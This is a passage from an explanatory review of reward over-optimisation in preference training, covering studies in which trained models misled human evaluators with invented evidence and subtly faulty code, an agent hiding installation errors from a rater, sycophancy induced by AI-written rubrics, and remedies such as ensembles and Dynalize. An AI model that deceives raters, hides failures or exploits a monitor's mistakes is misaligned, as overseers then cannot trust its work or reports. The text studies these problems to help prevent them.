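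The team trained the question-answering model with PPO against one of two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a preference model, so the team rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests. They had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests.

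Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
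|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Once the model had been trained on the task-specific preference model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become lazy, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

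The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote less readable code with fewer functions, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the team trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this result and found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training process had cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length. A check with GPT-4o found that about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened versions did not contain enough to answer the question. The preference models were not given the story. The policy could rarely work out the answer and the preference model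 couldn't check it, so the argument was almost the only thing left to improve. In their rerun of the original setup, the policy chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general preference model. They gave both the policy and the judge the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the preference score rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

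Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault: about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the programming result.

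That version also includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that hiding the story from the preference model imitates real people, who don't have time to check a long text. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because their own evaluators had the story.

People did make the measured errors when judging those outputs, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary, competent preference training produces such outputs. It leaves a narrower and more believable finding, that a policy learns to persuade when it can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise one. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

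*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its responses the top rating. In a test with a marketplace setting, the same training substantially increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

### An agent that hides an error message

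Agents make such judgements even harder because the rater can't see much of their work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a software assistant that has to install CUDA, a package for programming graphics cards, and a rater who reads the log afterwards. The assistant can install the package normally, skip it, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log is blank, as it would be if the assistant had skipped the installation.

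Suppose that half of all installation attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 6, a skipped installation 0, a failure with an error message −4, and a hidden failure −5, because it is harder to repair. A rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it skipped the installation. The rater therefore values a blank log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0, or −1.

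| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

A preference model that learns this rater's choices exactly will score hiding errors highest, and the assistant will learn to hide them. With these numbers, hiding errors stops looking best only if the rater suspects a hidden failure behind at least 80 per cent of blank logs. A rater who knew how the trained assistant behaves would suspect a hidden failure behind every blank log, and the apparent value of hiding errors would fall to its true value of 0.5. In practice, raters rarely know the assistant's behaviour that well.

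Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when raters overestimate an agent's work more than they would the best policy's, and the work looks better as a result, whether or not the agent intends it. Underestimation also causes problems. If a sceptical rater takes a log with little output to mean that the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to print pages of detail that the rater would rather not read. This is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

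They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, and that the same events always produce the same log. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the difference between apparent and true value is larger for it. Raters must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The result also applies to DPO, because removing the separate preference model doesn't change what the rater saw.

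If designers knew what a rater would believe after reading each possible log, they could try to correct for what the rater can't see by fitting a reward to those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four toy cases where ordinary training failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The fourth was a version of the CUDA problem, in which a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. No number of comparisons can determine the separate values of these two outcomes, so a reward that assigns an enormous value to succeeding with errors suppressed still fits every choice the rater makes.

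### More information, more time and more raters

The simplest remedy is to show raters what they are missing. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the image so that people could judge depth, and says this solved the problem. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues gives stronger evidence, since accuracy stayed near chance without the full stories and reached 72 per cent with them. But the policy and the judge were given the stories together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed judge.

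There is less evidence for giving people more time. The students judging programs used over nine of their ten minutes on average, which suggests that the limit mattered, but Wen and colleagues did not vary it. Their task-specific preference model learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet the evaluators' error rate rose by about 16 percentage points under that model, twice as much as under the general one. The untimed labels were of little use to the model because it couldn't see the story they referred to.

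Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling the choices of more raters. This reduces mistakes that only a minority of raters make, but increases mistakes that most of them make. Suppose five evaluators independently judge each wrong answer from the task-specific question-answering model, and the majority decides. Before training, a single evaluator approved 41 per cent of the wrong answers, and the majority would approve about 33 per cent. After training, a single evaluator approved 65 per cent, and the majority would approve about 77 per cent.

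### Help from AI models

AI models could help raters by breaking up a task, writing test cases, criticising an answer, or debating it with another model. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of this help don't test it on subtle errors that mislead people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) claims a benefit from debate when AI models provide the feedback, but it is unclear how well debate would work for human raters.

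An easier option is to help the preference model itself. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 preference model scored. The model then picked less sycophantic responses, but it still fell well short of the ideal judge.

AI judges can also introduce the errors they are supposed to catch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained copies of a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values, and other copies on rubrics for the opposite values.

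After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time and the second 36.9 per cent. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is modest, and the team had picked the values because they seemed likely to produce it. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

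### A few expert labels and many cheap ones

In medicine, law or education, an expert could judge a few hundred responses properly, while crowd workers could judge many thousands, but less well. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (2025) gives sufficient conditions under which the crowd workers' judgements provably reduce the number of expert labels needed to learn the right policy, and describes how to adapt a language model to benefit. The guarantee applies only to data that meet these conditions, so a designer would still have to find out whether the judgements of a particular group of raters do.

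*Predicting with Proxies* (2018) studies ordinary prediction, not preference models, in cases where cheap labels are wrong in only a few respects. Suppose a score adds up 100 features of a response, and crowd workers weigh 99 of them correctly but give too much credit for agreeing with the user. A model can learn all 100 weights from the crowd workers' labels, and expert labels are then needed only to correct one. The paper proves that such a method can do as well as common ways of combining the two kinds of data while using exponentially fewer expert labels. The method also predicted better on real data from online retail and healthcare. Preference-Based Reward Repair similarly keeps a written reward and learns only the correction.

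Raters' mistakes may vary with the type of claim. The Chatbot Arena gap was +14 points on valid factual claims and +23 on invalid moral ones, so a single adjustment for agreement would not fit both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing comparisons by type of claim and reweighting them before training, but they haven't tested whether this produces a less sycophantic model.

Expert labels also go out of date as the policy changes. In the question-answering task, evaluators approved 41 per cent of the model's mistakes before training and 65 per cent afterwards, so a correction based on its answers before training would have been too small.

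## What slows or prevents over-optimisation?

Developers can limit how far the policy moves, make the preference model harder to exploit, or correct the reward during training. Nearly all tests of these remedies replace human judgement with a gold model or an AI-judged benchmark, so they mostly measure errors in the preference model. To reduce mistakes in the comparisons themselves, developers need better-informed raters instead.

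### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty needs the fewest resources of any remedy, because it requires no new data, only the probability that the reference policy gives to each response. In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, however, it worked like early stopping and did not measurably raise the gold score at a given KL distance. It did raise the preference score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

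PPO already limits how far the policy can move from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect restraint seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on that drift, but they could not explain why.

The case for using a penalty anyway is that, at a fixed β, one policy best satisfies the penalised objective (unless the preference scores are heavy-tailed), and longer training brings the trained policy closer to it. With early stopping, the designer has to choose when to stop, and the right step depends on the policy, the preference model and the data. Both methods still require an estimate of the true objective, because the designer needs some outside measure to choose β or the stopping point. In a counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, a benchmark of simulated conversations could have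 served as that measure. The policy scored 3.69 out of 6 at its best checkpoint and 3.37 at the end of the run, so stopping at the best checkpoint would have avoided the loss.

Penalties also work better alongside a better reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies against a single preference model after flipping a quarter of its training labels. A penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but substantially lowered the policy's final gold score. When they trained on a cautious combination of scores from five preference models, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss in gold score.

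In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies roughly to convergence at several KL penalty weights and found that better preference models gave higher rewards for the same KL distance. They also point out that the penalty does not correct the preference model's errors, and that it restricts the policy even where there is good reason to trust the score.

Designers can instead penalise chi-squared divergence or cap the KL distance. In the language-model experiment on correlated proxies, the chi-squared penalty did about as well as a KL penalty. A cap is no better than a penalty at separating useful changes from exploits.

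### Ensembles of preference models

An ensemble is a group of preference models that learn the same task separately. If one of them happens to overrate a bad response, the others may not. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining their scores. Averaging is the simplest, but a single model that is badly wrong can still pull the average up. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the group. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses

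mean − λ × variance,

so the policy loses reward when the models disagree about its response.

The table shows invented scores from three preference models, with λ at 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Off-topic text | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0 |
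| Padded list | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 | 1 |
| Excellent but unusual answer | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.84 | 3 |

A policy trained against Model 1 alone would learn to write off-topic text. The average score still ranks that text above the sound answer, but both cautious scores rank it last, so the ensemble can catch this exploit. It doesn't catch the padded list. The cautious scores only penalise an answer when the models' scores for it differ, and all three models give the list nearly the same high score because they have learned to treat lists as helpful. The list therefore comes first however the scores are combined. Caution can also penalise good answers. In the last row, the models' scores for the excellent answer differ because it is unusual, and both cautious scores rank it below the sound one.

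Taking the lowest score also assumes that the models share a zero point, but training on comparisons doesn't give them one. If Model 3 scored every response 10 points higher, its score would never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

In the main experiments by Coste and colleagues, a gold model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The five models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training data. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious method over-optimised. Ensembles of small preference models (44 million parameters) improved the final gold score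 by up to about 30 per cent over the average single model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75 per cent, but plain averaging over-optimised.

Ensembles gave less protection under reinforcement learning, where the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only with the small KL penalty. Ensembles of four or five models usually did about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Ensembles still helped when each preference model was nearly as large as the policy. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, but the developer then has to run all five on every response during training.

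### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. That gave them 25 preference models per task and size, which performed almost identically on held-out data. The largest summarisation models, for instance, averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

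The differences appeared under optimisation. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with separate pretraining disagreed more than half the time. Models with shared pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, so an ensemble of them was less useful. Under best-of-n sampling, the largest single preference models picked summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining.

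The judge in that comparison was a larger preference model trained on the same human data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A second judge, PaLM-2, was not trained on that data. It also favoured the ensembles, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The two teams disagree about how well cautious scoring works. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, and that a plain average usually did as well as any other method. The flipped labels may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues found that noisy labels made their models disagree much more from the start of training, which gave cautious scoring more disagreement to correct for.

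Some exploits survived every ensemble. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dialogue data, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the source. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer claims meant fewer chances of error. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

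Ensembles that use less compute have this problem too. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with three output layers instead of three separate networks, and reports less over-optimisation than with a single output layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save compute, such as averaging the parameters of several models into one, and cites a finding that ensembles of small add-on adapters resist reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. All of these methods share most of the network. Since Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining alone leads models to make the same errors, the ensembles that save the most compute probably catch the fewest exploits.

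### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Another approach changes how a single preference model computes its score. An ordinary one turns a response into a long list of internal features and adds them up with fixed weights, and some of those features may track length or formatting rather than quality. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the last step with

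r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Here θ_k is how strongly factor k is present in a particular response, and Φ_k is how much that factor counts in general. Neither can be negative, so a factor can't subtract from the score. The model treats each one as a probability distribution instead of a single number, to represent uncertainty. Training rewards the model for predicting people's choices and penalises it for departing from a prior distribution. The aim is a sparse model, in which few factors are active in any response and many count for almost nothing.

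Suppose a short, correct answer has 3 units of a correctness factor and 1 of a length factor, while a long, wrong answer has 1 and 6. If the factors' general weights are 1 and 0.5, the wrong answer scores higher, at 4.0 to 3.5. If training shrinks the weight on length to 0.05, the correct answer scores higher, at 3.05 to 1.3. In a real model, the factors are unnamed, and Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to interpret them. On a set of test pairs, they found that the general weights corrected a wrong ranking in 25.5 per cent of cases and widened the margin of a right one in 64.9 per cent.

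The method made scores depend much less on length. The team tested it on difficult comparisons in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary preference model and 0.123 for theirs. But accuracy on these comparisons rose only from 33.6 to 36.3 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the new model preferred the worse response most of the time. Removing most of the correlation with length evidently did not teach the model to recognise the better response.

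On ordinary held-out comparisons, the method was more accurate than an ensemble. With 40,000 training examples and a 2-billion-parameter model, it scored 74.2 per cent, against 69.9 per cent for the ensemble and 68.8 per cent for a single standard model. It also worked well with small or noisy datasets. These results measure accuracy before optimisation, which does not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Duan and colleagues also report a best-of-n test in which optimising against the standard model led to over-optimisation as KL distance grew, while their method's scores stayed in line with the gold score.

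They also fine-tuned a Llama model with PPO against the new preference model and compared it with the original. GPT-4.1 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers half the time and the original's 22 per cent of the time, with the rest tied. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and on average preferred the fine-tuned model in 51 per cent and the original in 31 per cent, although one expert favoured the original in 42 per cent. This shows that training against the new preference model can improve a policy. It provides little evidence about over-optimisation, because the fine-tuned model was not compared with one trained against a standard preference model.

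The method added only about 8 per cent to the preference model's training time at 2 billion parameters and a little over 1 per cent at 8 billion, though it also adds a setting to tune. Duan and colleagues have not yet tested it on long tasks, tool use or conversations of several turns. The sparsity prior discourages factors that contribute little to predicting raters' choices, but misleading factors may predict those choices well. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, for example, length is a good predictor and training will tend to keep it.

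### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

New comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct errors that every member of an ensemble shares, as continued labelling did in the Atari experiments.

Updating a preference model during training requires repeated labelling and retraining, which takes much more work for written answers than for short clips with a simulated rater. Coste and colleagues collected all their comparisons in advance and leave open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining on new comparisons. The two methods should be compatible, since an ensemble could handle accidental errors between rounds of labelling while new labels correct the errors its models share, but the combination still needs to be tested.

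### Dynalize: penalties written during training

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues introduced Dynalize, which responds to exploits during training without new human labels. Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's recent responses. It is also shown each response's preference score, whether that score is above the average for its prompt, and the list of penalties already in force. It is instructed to find flaws that the preference model seems to reward and to describe each one precisely enough for a judge to check for it in a single response, though it may propose none.

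A proposed penalty needs evidence from responses to at least two prompts. A second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the behaviour, and each round adds at most one penalty to the list. A smaller language model then judges every training response against the whole list in one pass. The policy trains on

reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Suppose a counselling reply scores 1.8 but opens with filler and asks two questions at once, which triggers two penalties and reduces its reward to 0.8. A plainer reply that scores 1.2 and triggers no penalties keeps its full score, so training favours it. As in Preference-Based Reward Repair, the main reward stays in place, and the correction lowers the value of behaviour that the main reward overrates. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it. The penalty writer runs in the background,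 so training doesn't have to wait for it.

The team tested Dynalize on counselling and creative writing. The preference model for counselling was based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the one for writing was based on people's preferences between stories. Each run lasted 200 steps, and each step used 32 prompts with 16 responses to each. The counselling benchmark scores conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and the writing benchmark scores stories from 0 to 100.

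| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, preference model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The policies trained without penalties ended with higher preference scores and lower benchmark scores than those trained with them. Much of the penalised policies' advantage at step 200 comes from avoiding the decline, but stopping the other runs at their best checkpoints would have avoided it too. The difference between the best checkpoints, 0.23 points in counselling and 3.2 in creative writing, is a fairer measure of what Dynalize adds to early stopping. The runs with penalties also declined slightly after their peaks, so the method slowed over-optimisation but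 did not entirely stop it.

#### The patterns it found

Dynalize produced 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in creative writing. The counselling list includes stacking several questions in one reply, restating the patient's words at length, and telling patients what they have realised before they say it. The stories had cosmic stakes, villains who converted after one short speech, and endings that continued long after the plot had finished.

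After training on the counselling preference model alone, more than 90 per cent of the policy's replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four. With Dynalize, the average reply triggered fewer than two. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at low rates.

Many of these habits are harmless in a single reply and become faults only when repeated. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the story-writing policy's unscored reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from also rose without penalties, from 1 to 59 per cent. With Dynalize, "Okay" also spread until a penalty covered it. The penalty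 writer can detect such repetition because it reads responses to 16 different prompts together.

Longer conversations did not prevent over-optimisation. Baldo and colleagues let the counselling policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The preference model's input then included the policy's earlier replies, so it might have given repetition a lower score. Benchmark scores still rose and then fell without penalties, but they stayed high when penalties were applied.

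The method can only react to exploits that have already spread. Each round samples two responses to each of 16 prompts and needs evidence from two of those prompts. If a habit appears independently in 1 per cent of responses, a round has about a 4 per cent chance of producing enough evidence. If it appears in 10 per cent, the chance is 84 per cent. The method is therefore much better suited to verbal tics, which do little damage before they become common, than to rare but serious failures, such as one dangerous piece of advice in a thousand replies.

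#### Retraining on the discovered exploits

Dynalize's penalties and the responses that triggered them can be used to train a better preference model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored highly with the original preference model, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples, trained a new preference model, and started again with a new policy.

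The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the preference score kept climbing. The old and new preference models were almost equally accurate on the test comparisons, at 78.48 and 78.61 per cent respectively, so their accuracy did not indicate either over-optimisation or a way to prevent it.

Baldo and colleagues say that the exploits in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones. One was the opposite, with replies of a word or two that ended the conversation coldly, perhaps because the new pairs had trained the preference model to penalise padding. But the new list of penalties also includes stacked questions, long restatements and questions with ready-made options, which were all on the first list. Retraining therefore seems to have left some old weaknesses in place and opened new ones. Adding Dynalize to the new preference model did keep benchmark scores up.

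The result is good evidence that one round of retraining on known exploits is not enough, but weaker evidence against fresh comparisons in general. The new labels came from an AI judge and the old preference model's scores, not from psychologists, so any bias that the penalties had missed could carry over into the new pairs. The team also retrained only once, between runs, whereas the Atari agents kept to the intended task because new labels kept arriving while they trained.

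#### Who judges the result?

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in the counselling benchmark and judged both benchmarks. If it is biased against stacked questions, it will penalise them in training and then give higher marks to a policy that avoids them. Baldo and colleagues checked for this by having two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. Averaged over the last 50 steps, Dynalize's advantage was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as judge, 0.46 with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A quirk of one judge is therefore unlikely to explain the counselling result. They report no such check for creative writing.

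The benchmarks are also proxies for quality. The counselling score averages five criteria, and about half of the gain came from one of them, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated or formulaic phrasing. The penalties target exactly those faults. The policy also scored better on clinical accuracy, ethics, assessment and rapport, but by much less (0.19 to 0.35 points). These results came from a single pair of runs with simulated patients, so they don't show that real patients would benefit.

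Dynalize also makes the reward depend on two more language models. The smaller judge reads every training response, which adds to the cost of training, and its verdicts are part of what the policy optimises. In the tampering experiments with a small coding model, policies learned to exploit a monitor's repeatable mistakes, and they could do the same with this judge. The penalty writer can also mistake something good for a flaw. Psychologists may have preferred replies that explain why an exercise works because some patients find the explanation useful. GLM 5.2 classed several forms of such explanation as padding, and the policy learned to follow its judgement over the psychologists'.
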